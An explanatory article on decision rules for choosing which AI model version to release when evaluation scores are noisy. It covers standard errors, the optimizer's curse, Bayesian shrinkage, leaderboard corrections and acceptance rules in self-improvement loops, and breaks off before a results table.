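# Decision rules for choosing which AI system to release when evaluations are noisy

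## What is being chosen, and which decision rules are available?

A developer about to release an AI system usually has more than one version to choose from. These may be checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model from different points in its training, or one model with different prompts, tools or safety filters. The developer puts each version through an evaluation, which is a set of test items and a way of scoring the answers, and then releases one version or none. The scores are only estimates of how good each version is, because a version may also score well through luck with the items or because the test rewards something its users do not need. A decision rule is a fixed procedure for making the choice using the scores and what the developer knows about their errors.

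Researchers in several fields have studied this kind of choice without AI releases in mind. Statistical decision theory is the study of how to act on data when the underlying facts are uncertain. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, trace it to Abraham Wald's work of 1950. Machine learning has the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. In most bandit research, the gambler keeps playing and learns along the way. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analysed a case where the gambler must make a single choice of machine using only a fixed record of past plays, which is longer for some machines than for others. The release decision has the same form, with model versions as the machines and test items as the plays.

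### Candidates, true values and scores

The candidates, numbered i = 1, …, k, are the versions that the developer could release. The true value θᵢ of candidate i is how well it would perform in its intended use, measured in percentage points. Nobody observes θᵢ directly, but the developer sees the evaluation's estimate of it, the score xᵢ, and can calculate a standard error sᵢ, the typical size of the random error in that score. The regret from releasing candidate i is maxⱼ θⱼ − θᵢ, the true value of the best available candidate minus that of the chosen one. Releasing none of the versions can be treated as candidate 0, whose value θ₀ is that of keeping the current system. The developer knows θ₀ well enough to give it a standard error of zero.

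For example, a developer might have four candidates. A scored 82 per cent on 1,476 items, B scored 85 per cent on 80 items, C scored 84 per cent on 215, and D scored 81 per cent on 24. We also assume that θ₀ is below 80, low enough that the developer will want to release one of them.

Uneven testing like this has ordinary causes. *Optimal stopping*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes frontier evaluations that need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while quick release cycles leave less time to run them. The institute's software stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, and in trials it saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned runs. The 14 benchmarks that Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) audited in *SOTA or Luck?* had between 50 and 988 tasks each, so B's 80 items and C's 215 are not unusual.

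### Random error

Part of the random error in a score comes from the choice of items, since another set of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool and asks how far the score on the draw is likely to fall from the score on the pool. For items that a candidate either passes or fails, with a share p passed out of n, the standard error is

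s = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For B this is √(0.85 × 0.15/80) = 0.040, or 4 percentage points. The same sum gives 1 point for A, 2.5 for C and 8 for D. Because n sits under a square root, halving a standard error takes four times as many items. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which for A means roughly 80 to 84 and for D roughly 65 to 97. (The numbers are slightly stylised: a single run over 24 pass-or-fail items can produce 79 or 83 per cent but not 81.)

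The other part of random error is that a model can answer the same item differently each time it runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in steps, ten times each on the 500 software-repair tasks of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The spread remained even with the temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. Newer agents also vary. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make existing programs run faster, the standard deviation of an agent's score over three rounds was 0.6 to 3.9 points, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed.

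With one run per item, the formula above already covers both parts. Repeating each item shrinks only the run-to-run part. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly across items from 0 to 1, repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error), and only more items can reduce the rest. That remainder can be large. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks. It averaged 54.6 per cent, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 46.2 to 63.0. That implies a standard error a little above 4 points, about the same as B's. More attempts would hardly narrow the interval, because scores vary far more between tasks than between attempts at the same task.

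The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a benchmark with many variants of each problem template. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual error bars also tend to be much too narrow below a few hundred items, according to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The uncertainty about B and D is therefore probably greater than their standard errors of 4 and 8 suggest. The example uses all four figures as given to keep the arithmetic simple.

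### Systematic error

Systematic error is a gap between score and true value that more items of the same test do not remove. It arises because the test differs from the use. With bᵢ for the systematic error in candidate i's score and eᵢ for the random error,

xᵢ = θᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ.

A bigger test shrinks eᵢ, whose typical size is sᵢ, and leaves bᵢ where it was.

*OWE-Bench* measures such a gap in current models. Agents could study or test against a set of provided cases while they worked. Cole and colleagues then graded the finished work on both the provided cases and hidden ones, using the same formula. Across 14 models and 21 tasks, scores were on average 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, with a 95 per cent interval of 16 to 19. Two of the tasks use provided cases from a different domain by design, and excluding those tasks reduces the gap to 12 points. A developer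 who tested only on the provided cases would base the release decision on scores inflated by the full gap.

A gap of the same size for every candidate would not change their ranking and would matter only when deciding whether to release any of them. The gap in *OWE-Bench* varied between models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher on the provided cases, about twice the median gap of the other thirteen models, and ranking the models on those cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth.

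An evaluation can use realistic cases but grade them differently from how users would. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, had four open-source maintainers review 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The benchmark's automated grader gave pass rates 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR notes that the agents could not revise their work after feedback, so the gap may be smaller for a developer whose users would send poor work back for another try. Systematic error can also be negative. AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed computing budget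 can understate what newer agents can do.

The standard errors of A, B, C and D cover random error only, and the example begins with every bᵢ at zero.

### The rules

Every rule has to deal with the same difficulty, which is that the decision maker knows how good each action would be in each possible state of the world, but not which state is the true one. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to reduce each action's values across states to a single number and choose the action with the best number. For a release decision, the actions are the candidates, and a state is one combination of their true values, θ = (θ₁, …, θₖ).

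In the formulas below, c is the number of standard errors to add or subtract. A prior π is the developer's probability distribution for the true values before seeing the scores, and μᵢ(π) is the posterior mean of candidate i, its expected true value after the developer combines π with the scores. Θ is the set of states the developer regards as possible, and Γ is a set of priors.

| Rule | Release the candidate with the | In words |
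|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | highest xᵢ | Take the best raw score. |
| Highest expected value | highest μᵢ(π) | Combine the scores with one prior and take the best posterior mean. |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | highest xᵢ + c·sᵢ | Judge each candidate by the top of its error range. |
| LCB (lower confidence bound) | highest xᵢ − c·sᵢ | Judge each candidate by the bottom of its error range. |
| Maximin | highest value of: min over θ in Θ of θᵢ | Take the candidate whose worst case is best. |
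| Minimax regret | lowest value of: max over θ in Θ of (maxⱼ θⱼ − θᵢ) | Take the candidate whose largest possible regret is smallest. |
| Robust-Bayesian | highest value of: min over π in Γ of μᵢ(π) | Judge each candidate by its lowest posterior mean over a set of priors. |

Machine-learning researchers call the plug-in rule greedy. It is the rule most obviously exposed to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the chosen option's estimate to exceed its true value because the developer chose that option for its high estimate. Xiao and colleagues write the plug-in, UCB and LCB rules as one formula, xᵢ + α/√nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of observations. An α of zero gives the plug-in rule, a positive α gives UCB and a negative α gives LCB. If every candidate had the same number of observations, the added term would be the same for all of them, so the choice of α would make no difference.

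UCB is best known from bandit problems where the learner keeps collecting data. LCB is used in offline reinforcement learning, where a system must learn how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) applies LCB by using that record to compute a lower bound on each action's average reward, then choosing the action with the highest bound.

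*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases. Maximin ranks candidates by how badly they could do. Minimax regret ranks them by how far they could fall short of the best that was achievable in the same state, so a state in which every candidate does badly counts for little.

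Statisticians call the robust-Bayesian rule Γ-minimax, an idea that *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) credits to Robbins in 1951. It suits a decision maker who faces ambiguity, which is uncertainty that one probability distribution cannot express. Lim and Park note that the rule reduces to choosing the highest expected value if Γ holds a single prior, and to maximin if Γ holds every possible prior on Θ. The version in the table applies after the developer has seen the scores. A developer could instead use the same criterion beforehand to choose a plan for every possible set of scores, but *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes that this plan and the choice made after seeing them do not generally agree.

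### Four rules applied to four candidates

Suppose c is 2 and the prior for each candidate is a normal distribution with mean 80 and standard deviation 3. Before testing, the developer therefore expects nearly all such candidates to have true values between 74 and 86.

| Candidate | Items | Standard error | Score | UCB | LCB | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,476 | 1 | 82 | 84 | 80 | 81.8 |
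| B | 80 | 4 | 85 | 93 | 77 | 81.8 |
| C | 215 | 2.5 | 84 | 89 | 79 | 82.4 |
| D | 24 | 8 | 81 | 97 | 65 | 80.1 |
| Released | | | B | D | A | C |

The plug-in rule selects B, UCB selects D, LCB selects A, and C has the highest posterior mean. The first three columns of results need only addition and subtraction. To calculate a candidate's posterior mean, multiply its lead over the prior mean of 80 by 9/(9 + sᵢ²), where 9 is the prior variance, and add the result to 80. A and B tie because 90 per cent of A's 2-point lead equals 36 per cent of B's 5-point lead. C's posterior mean is slightly higher because it includes 59 per cent of a 4-point lead.

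Some of these margins are small, and a rule's settings matter as much as the choice of rule. With c at 1 instead of 2, LCB selects C, whose lower bound of 81.5 beats the 81 of both A and B, while B and D tie at 89 under UCB. Maximin, minimax regret and the robust-Bayesian rule cannot select a system until the developer specifies Θ or Γ. A simple choice for Θ is to let each true value lie anywhere within two standard errors of its score. The worst cases are then the figures in the LCB column, and maximin selects A.

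## Why does the best-scoring candidate usually disappoint?

Under the plug-in rule, the developer releases candidate B because it has the highest score, 85 per cent. Choosing the highest score favours candidates that were lucky with the test items as well as those that are better, so the developer should expect B to do worse than 85 per cent in use. B's posterior mean is about 3 points below its score, even though the test has no systematic error.

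James Smith and Robert Winkler named this disappointment the optimizer's curse in 2006. It has the same structure as the winner's curse, which Xu and colleagues trace to auctions for oil leases. The highest bidder for a lease was often the company that had most overestimated how much oil it held.

### Why the highest score is biased

Each score is unbiased on its own. If the developer repeated B's test many times with new items, B's scores would average to its true value. The bias comes from looking at all the scores before deciding which one to quote.

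In a small example adapted from Smith and Winkler, two candidates both have a true value of 80, and each one's test score is equally likely to be 4 points too high or 4 points too low. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one candidate scores 84, so the winning score is 84. In the fourth, both scores are low and the winning score is 76. The winning score therefore averages 82, which is 2 points above the winner's true value, even though each test is right on average.

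Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short general proof. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and t the candidate with the highest true value. Then

x_w − θ_w ≥ x_w − θ_t ≥ x_t − θ_t.

The first step holds because θ_t is at least as large as θ_w, and the second because x_w is at least as large as x_t. The scores don't affect which candidate is t, so x_t − θ_t averages zero over repeated tests. The winner's overstatement, x_w − θ_w, therefore averages zero or more. It averages more than zero if another candidate has any chance of scoring above t.

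The proof assumes only that the scores are unbiased. The errors can have any distribution, differ in size between candidates and depend on one another. The regret from releasing w is θ_t − θ_w. Since w scores at least as high as t, and t's score averages θ_t, w's score averages at least θ_t. Average regret under the plug-in rule is therefore never larger than the average overstatement, and it can be much smaller.

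### How large the overstatement is

In Smith and Winkler's best-known case, three candidates have the same true value, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. The winner's score is then 0.85 standard errors too high on average. For K such candidates, the chance that the largest error is below v is F(v)ᴷ, where F(v) is the chance that a single candidate's error is below v. The average largest error can be calculated from this distribution.

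| Equally good candidates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement, in standard errors | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

The overstatement grows quickly at first and then slowly as the number of candidates increases. If a lab privately tested 27 equally good variants on 80 items each, with B's standard error of 4 points, and published only the best score, that score would be about 8 points too high. The same selection happens in each round of a self-improvement loop, where a system keeps the best-scoring of its own modified versions.

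The four candidates in the example have unequal standard errors, so the figure of 1.03 does not apply directly. If all four had the same true value, the winner's score would overstate it by about 4.6 points on average (calculated by numerical integration). D, with only 24 items, would win about 39 per cent of the time, more often than any other candidate.

The best-scoring candidate disappoints most when all the candidates have equal true values. A candidate that is clearly better than the rest usually comes first without a lucky score. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three candidates whose true values were evenly spaced. When those values were one standard error apart, the winner's score overstated its true value by 0.54 standard errors, according to Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which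 made the effect appear to fade much too fast as the spacing increased.

| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Average overstatement, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The corrected figures matter for releases because the versions that reach a final comparison are often close. A developer whose three candidates are one standard error apart will choose the best one nearly three times in four, but the score it reports will be half a standard error too high on average.

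Testing every candidate on the same items also reduces the effect. An easy set of items raises all the scores, so it does not help any one candidate win. In the two-candidate case above, if both scores were always high or low together, the winning score would be 84 half the time and 76 otherwise, which averages to the true value of 80. For normal errors of equal size with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 removes about 29 per cent of it.

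### The overstatement on public leaderboards

Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score. Nobody knows the models' true values, so their method, RULER, uses the benchmark's own tasks to imitate a new draw of tasks. It starts from a table with a row for each of the N tasks and a column for each model.

1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, with replacement. They set m to N^0.9, which is 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500.
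2. Rank the models on those tasks alone and find the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the m tasks and subtract its score on all N.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N).

The difference in step 3 estimates how much luck contributed to that model's top score in the draw. Step 4 scales the result down because a smaller set of tasks is noisier. Drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between models' scores on the same task.

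Drawing fewer than N tasks helps because the usual method, which draws N, works badly when models are nearly tied. The gap between two such models' observed scores is mostly luck, but drawing N tasks amounts to assuming the gap is real, and so underestimates how easily the order could have changed. In a smaller draw, the noise is large compared with that gap, but very small draws hide real differences too.

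A February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, had 173 models and 500 tasks. Two models tied for first place at 79.2 per cent, and RULER lowers both scores to 78.3. This 0.9-point correction is far smaller than the table for equal candidates would suggest. A score of 79.2 per cent on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so if the 173 models were independent and equally good, the winner's score would be nearly 5 points too high. But the models vary widely in quality, and they all attempted the same tasks.

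Even so, an estimated overstatement of 0.9 points is large for this leaderboard. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The order at the top is also uncertain. The top three models came first in 30.5, 29.0 and 26.4 per cent of the draws. Xu and colleagues gave each model a range of ranks covering 80 per cent of its draws. Starting from the top, they added models to a group as long as all the ranges in it shared at least one rank. The first group contained 13 models, or 24 when the ranges covered 95 per cent of draws.

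The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench (988 tasks) to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench (50 tasks), and it exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. Twelve of the benchmarks had more than one model in the first group.

To check the corrections, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves, chose a winner on one half and scored it again on the other. They did this 200 times per benchmark. Before correction, the average gap between the winner's two scores was 2.38 points in size across the 14 benchmarks. Applying RULER to the first half reduced it to 0.73. (Both figures are for half-size benchmarks, where the overstatement is about 1.4 times as large as on the full set.)

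The correction is less reliable on a single small benchmark. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high, and RULER removed only 4.6 of those points. On a set of 50 airline customer-service tasks, it removed 1.6 points too many. The correction also accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, so any advantage from training on the test items or submitting many versions remains.

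Adding tasks reduces the overstatement at the same rate as the standard error. Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the expected overstatement on SWE-bench Verified to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks instead of 500.

### What a second test removes

RULER needs every model's result on the same tasks, which the developer in the example does not have. More simply, the developer can choose a candidate using the existing scores, then test it on new items and report only the new score. The developer can also split the existing items, using one part to choose the candidate and the other to score it, but this leaves fewer items for making the choice. In both cases, the luck that helped the candidate win does not affect the second score.

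A candidate can also win because of a large systematic error, which a second test of the same kind would not remove. Suppose four candidates have the same true value, random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, and systematic errors that vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 3. The combined standard deviation is 5, so the winner's score is about 5.2 points too high on average. A retest would lower the score by about 3.3 points on average, leaving it about 1.9 points too high.

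The remaining part can be much larger when the developer predicts performance from a statistical model instead of measuring it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove that the curse can then persist no matter how much data there is or how it is split. Their example has a single setting t, between 0 and 1, which could be the strictness of a safety filter. Suppose the true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 100 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1, where the filter refuses every request.

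An analyst has unlimited, error-free data spread evenly over all settings and fits a straight line starting from zero. The line's highest prediction is 99.5, at t = 1, so the analyst chooses that setting, but the true outcome there is 0. The line is close to the truth at most settings, and its typical error is under 6 points, so a check of its average accuracy would be reassuring. Splitting the data does not help because each half gives the same line.

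Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no version of it matches the true relationship. Choosing the option with the highest prediction favours those the model overestimates most. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for models that could match the true relationship but whose fitting method pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, as many machine-learning methods do.

They also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to one of 43 locations to improve their chances of finding work. In the simulation, no way of assigning them could raise the overall employment rate. Yet a published method, which uses the same fitted model to choose the assignments and to judge them, estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent. The simulation shows that the method would have produced large estimates whether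 or not those gains were real.

This problem does not affect A, B, C and D as described in the example, because each score is a plain average over items the candidate attempted, and Bastani and colleagues accept that splitting works in that case. It would affect a developer who used a fitted model to estimate the scores of untested configurations, or to send each user's request to the candidate it predicted would handle it best.

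### Reporting a score after a search

Instead of choosing from a fixed list of candidates, many developers use software that writes a prompt, then repeatedly tests it on benchmark items and revises it. The items then influence which prompts are written as well as which one is chosen, so the final prompt's score on them is a poor guide to its performance on new items.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting method for this situation, called SIREN. After the search finishes, the developer freezes the search's shortlist of prompts and sets aside a pool of items that the search never used. SIREN randomly splits this pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to give each prompt a weight that rises with its score, then applies those weights to the prompts' scores on the other half. The developer reports the average over the ten splits.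 Resampling then gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores, without rerunning the search.

SIREN was tested on the mathematics and law questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. The highest score in the pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that value.

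The optimizer's curse probably does not account for most of that difference. The reference value is the performance of SIREN's weighted mixture of prompts, and the weights in these experiments were nearly equal. If two prompts scored 40 and 30 per cent, the better one would get a weight of only about 52 per cent. A developer who released the better prompt would be right to expect it to beat the mixture.

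Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, judging each method by how well it predicted the fresh-data performance of the system it would release. The average error was 0.22 points for quoting the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. In these experiments, therefore, the main protection against optimism was the separate pool of items, which both methods used. SIREN's advantage is its confidence interval. In controlled tests where candidates were nearly tied, intervals for a rule that always takes the top scorer contained the right value as little as 89.8 per cent of the time, against 93.7 to 96.0 per cent with SIREN's weights.

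The interval describes the shortlist that this run of the search produced and does not account for how a second run might have turned out.

### Correcting the score or changing the choice

The best-scoring candidate may be the right choice even if its score is inflated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes the curse as over-optimism about the value of a decision, which may still be the best one available. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, two models with true success rates of 50.0 and 50.5 per cent each attempt 500 tasks. The winner's score is about 1.25 percentage points too high on average. The worse model wins 43 per cent of the time, but it is only half a point worse, so the average regret, or loss from not always choosing the better model, is about 0.2 points.

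RULER corrects the models' scores but doesn't change which model is chosen. The amount it subtracts depends on the leaderboard position, not the particular model, and the report keeps the models in their original order even if the corrected scores would put them in a different one. This is reasonable when all the models have attempted the same tasks and have similar standard errors, because the candidate with the highest raw score then usually has the highest expected value too, and only its score needs to be lowered.

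The number still matters when the developer compares it with something other than the other candidates, such as a safety threshold, a promise to customers or the system already in use. Suppose the current system in the example had a known value of 83. All four candidates have expected true values below 83, so a developer who wanted the highest expected value would release none of them, even though B's raw score of 85 favours replacing the current system.

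A correction can change the winner when its size differs between candidates. The posterior means in the example come from shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the prior mean. Shrinkage lowers B's score by 3.2 points but C's by only 1.6, so C overtakes B.

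## When is it enough to choose the highest expected value?

In the example, a developer who chooses the system with the highest posterior mean, rather than the highest raw score, picks C instead of B. This expected-value rule does better on average than the plug-in rule if the prior is right and the values include every loss the developer cares about.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose a candidate's true value θ has a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and its score x has a normally distributed error with standard error s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value given the score is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting that score if it were true. Taking logarithms and dropping constants leaves

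−(θ − m)²/2τ² − (x − θ)²/2s².

The first term penalises values far from the prior mean, and the second penalises values far from the score. The sum is quadratic in θ, so the posterior distribution is also normal and has its mean at its peak. At the peak the derivative is zero, which gives (x − θ)/s² = (θ − m)/τ². Solving for θ gives the posterior mean:

μ = w·x + (1 − w)·m, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

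The weight w is close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a noisy one. The posterior variance, which measures the remaining uncertainty about θ, is w·s². With the example's prior mean of 80 and standard deviation of 3, the results are:

| Candidate | Score | Standard error | Weight on score | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 0.90 | 81.8 | 0.9 |
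| B | 85 | 4 | 0.36 | 81.8 | 2.4 |
| C | 84 | 2.5 | 0.59 | 82.4 | 1.9 |
| D | 81 | 8 | 0.12 | 80.1 | 2.8 |

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every candidate has the same prior and standard error, w is the same for all of them, so shrinkage cannot change their order. With a standard error of 4 for all four candidates, the posterior means would be 81.8 for B, 81.4 for C, 80.7 for A and 80.4 for D, the same order as the raw scores.

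When standard errors are unequal, the option with the highest estimate may not be the best. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post about Smith and Winkler's paper, describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by about 20 coins in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice.

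C has the highest posterior mean across a range of priors. If the prior mean is 80, C ranks first for any prior standard deviation between about 2.1 and 5.7 points. A narrower prior favours A, whose score needs the least correction. A wider one favours B, which has the highest raw score, because the posterior means move closer to the raw scores. If the standard deviation stays at 3, C ranks first for any prior mean between about 78.2 and 82.4, with A first below that range and B first just above it. D ranks first only if the prior mean is above 87. The developer would then have expected more from every candidate than any of them scored, and would have the least evidence against D.

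### Why a correct prior removes the optimizer's curse

Let k be the candidate with the highest posterior mean, μₖ. Once the developer has the scores, k and μₖ are fixed, and k's true value, θₖ, has expected value μₖ by definition. The average difference between θₖ and μₖ is therefore zero for every possible set of scores, and so it is zero overall. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and adds that this rule also makes better choices than the plug-in rule. Given the scores, the expected true value of the plug-in rule's choice is that candidate's posterior mean, which cannot be higher than μₖ.

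Suppose the developer repeatedly chooses among four candidates whose true values follow the prior and whose scores have standard errors of 4. The winning score averages 85.1, but the winner's true value and posterior mean both average 81.9.

This guarantee holds on average over many sets of candidates, so shrinkage can still be wrong for a particular candidate. If B's true value were 85, its posterior mean would average 81.8 over repeated tests, which is too low. The developer accepts such errors because, under this prior, a score of 85 on 80 items more often comes from a worse candidate that scored well by luck.

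Reporting only the winner does not require any further correction. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the case where each candidate has its own true value drawn from the prior and the developer selects using the same scores it analyses. The result does not cover a developer who tests one unchanged candidate several times and keeps only the passing results.

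### What happens if the prior is wrong

A very wide prior leaves the scores almost unchanged, so the expected-value rule becomes nearly identical to the plug-in rule. The proof still holds, because if true values varied that widely, the best candidate would usually be far ahead and luck would seldom decide the winner. The curse that affects the plug-in rule returns when the developer's prior is wider than the real spread of true values. In the example with four equally tested candidates, a developer who assumed a standard deviation of 6 instead of 3 would expect 83.6 from the winner and get 81.9. Setting the prior mean 3 points too high would overstate the winner's value by 1.9 points.

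Neither mistake would change the choice in that example, because the standard errors are equal. When they are unequal, a wrong prior can also lead to choosing the wrong candidate.

Mudd and colleagues at Meta simulated other ways that shrinkage can fail. A normal prior shrinks results too much if a few changes are far better than the rest, and in extreme cases it does worse than the raw results. Shrinkage also goes wrong if the firm selects changes on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but analyses only one. They propose a wider prior for results further from the prior mean, so that very large results keep almost their full size. They tested this on 167 Meta experiments that had been repeated on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage predicted the repeat results with 12 per cent less error than the raw estimates, and their method with 21 per cent less. C still has the highest estimate under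 their formula, at 82.0 against 81.7 for B.

A developer can estimate a prior from earlier candidates. Suppose past scores had standard errors of 4 points and a standard deviation of 5. Of their variance of 25, 16 would come from noise and 9 from real differences, which gives the example's prior standard deviation of 3. A new kind of system has no such record. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly, and a developer in that position may prefer to use several priors.

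### Caution without a separate rule

Choosing the highest expected value can still take rare disasters into account. Suppose B, C and D can run commands on customers' computers and A cannot. Each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing damage that the developer considers as bad as losing 5,000 points of performance. This lowers each one's expected value by 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 points. C's falls from 82.4 to 77.4 and B's falls to 76.8, so the developer releases A, whose expected value is 81.8.

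C's original lead over A was only 0.56 points, so about a 1 in 9,000 chance of the damage would be enough to change the decision. C's evaluation could not measure a risk that small. Even if 1 in 1,000 uses caused the damage, a test of 215 items would miss it about 81 per cent of the time. The developer would have to estimate the risk in some other way, for instance from what the commands can do.

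Expected value can also allow for a dislike of ordinary uncertainty. The calculations so far count a gain of 5 points as exactly offsetting a loss of 5. A developer who minds losses more can replace points with a utility function, which converts each outcome into how much the developer values it, and then choose the highest expected utility. With the common form u(θ) = −exp(−aθ), where a larger a means more caution, a candidate with a normal posterior is worth the same as a guaranteed true value of

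μ − a·v/2,

where v is its posterior variance. At a = 0.5, A is worth 81.6, C 81.4, B 80.4 and D 78.2, so the developer releases A. Someone with this utility function would give up about 0.9 points to avoid an even gamble between gaining and losing 2. The choice moves from C to A once that figure passes about 0.7.

### Replacing a system already in use

Many release decisions concern a single change to the current system. Let δ be the change's true gain, with prior mean m and standard deviation τ, and let d be the measured gain, with standard error s. The shrinkage formula gives an expected gain of w·d + (1 − w)·m. This is positive, and the developer should make the change, if

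d > −m·s²/τ².

The required measured gain is the negative of the mean true effect, multiplied by the ratio of the noise variance to the effect variance. Suppose such changes make the system 2 points worse on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 2, and the measurement has a standard error of 4. The required gain is then 2 × 16/4 = 8 points. The measurement gets a weight of 0.2 and the prior a weight of 0.8, so the expected true gain at 8 points is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0. Four times as many test items would reduce the standard error to 2 and the required gain to 2 points. If changes were neutral on average, any positive measured gain would be enough.

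*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) derives this threshold for firms that test changes in experiments. It compares the threshold with the usual practice of adopting a change when its gain is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, which requires a gain of 1.645 standard errors. That practice is too lenient in the example above, where it would require 6.6 points, but too strict in the paper's example. There, a firm expects an innovation to reduce revenue by 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and tests it in 110 of its business units. The best threshold is a measured gain of 1.6 per cent, but significance would require 4.7 per cent. A significant result also does not show that a change works. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) analysed 2,766 website experiments and estimated that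 18 to 25 per cent of the effects significant at the 5 per cent level were not real.

The developer can reduce the noise by testing both versions on the same items and comparing them item by item. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recommends this over shrinking the two scores separately. Scores from a shared test are correlated, which makes the right amount of shrinkage hard to estimate. Even if shrinkage made each score more accurate, the ranking might not improve.

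### A test in self-improvement loops

A self-improvement loop makes this replacement decision repeatedly. A language model proposes changes to its own instructions, and the loop keeps each change that passes an acceptance rule. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) compares several such rules. Hu and Tang wrote down the main study's design and five hypotheses before the first run.

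In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of it. The loop scored them on the same 16, 64 or 256 items in all 20 rounds. Hu and Tang measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and school mathematics. The study had four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each rule and number of items.

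The acceptance rules included:

- **Greedy acceptance**, which takes the best-scoring new version if it beats the current one. This is the plug-in rule.
- **The Bayesian gate**, which takes the version with the highest expected gain if both that and its measured gain are positive. Its prior came from pilot runs in which Hu and Tang had also scored every version on 600 items.
- **The confirmation test**, which picks a version on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the current one on the other half.

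The table shows how far the final score exceeded held-out accuracy under greedy acceptance, and how much held-out accuracy each rule gained with 16 items. All figures are in percentage points.

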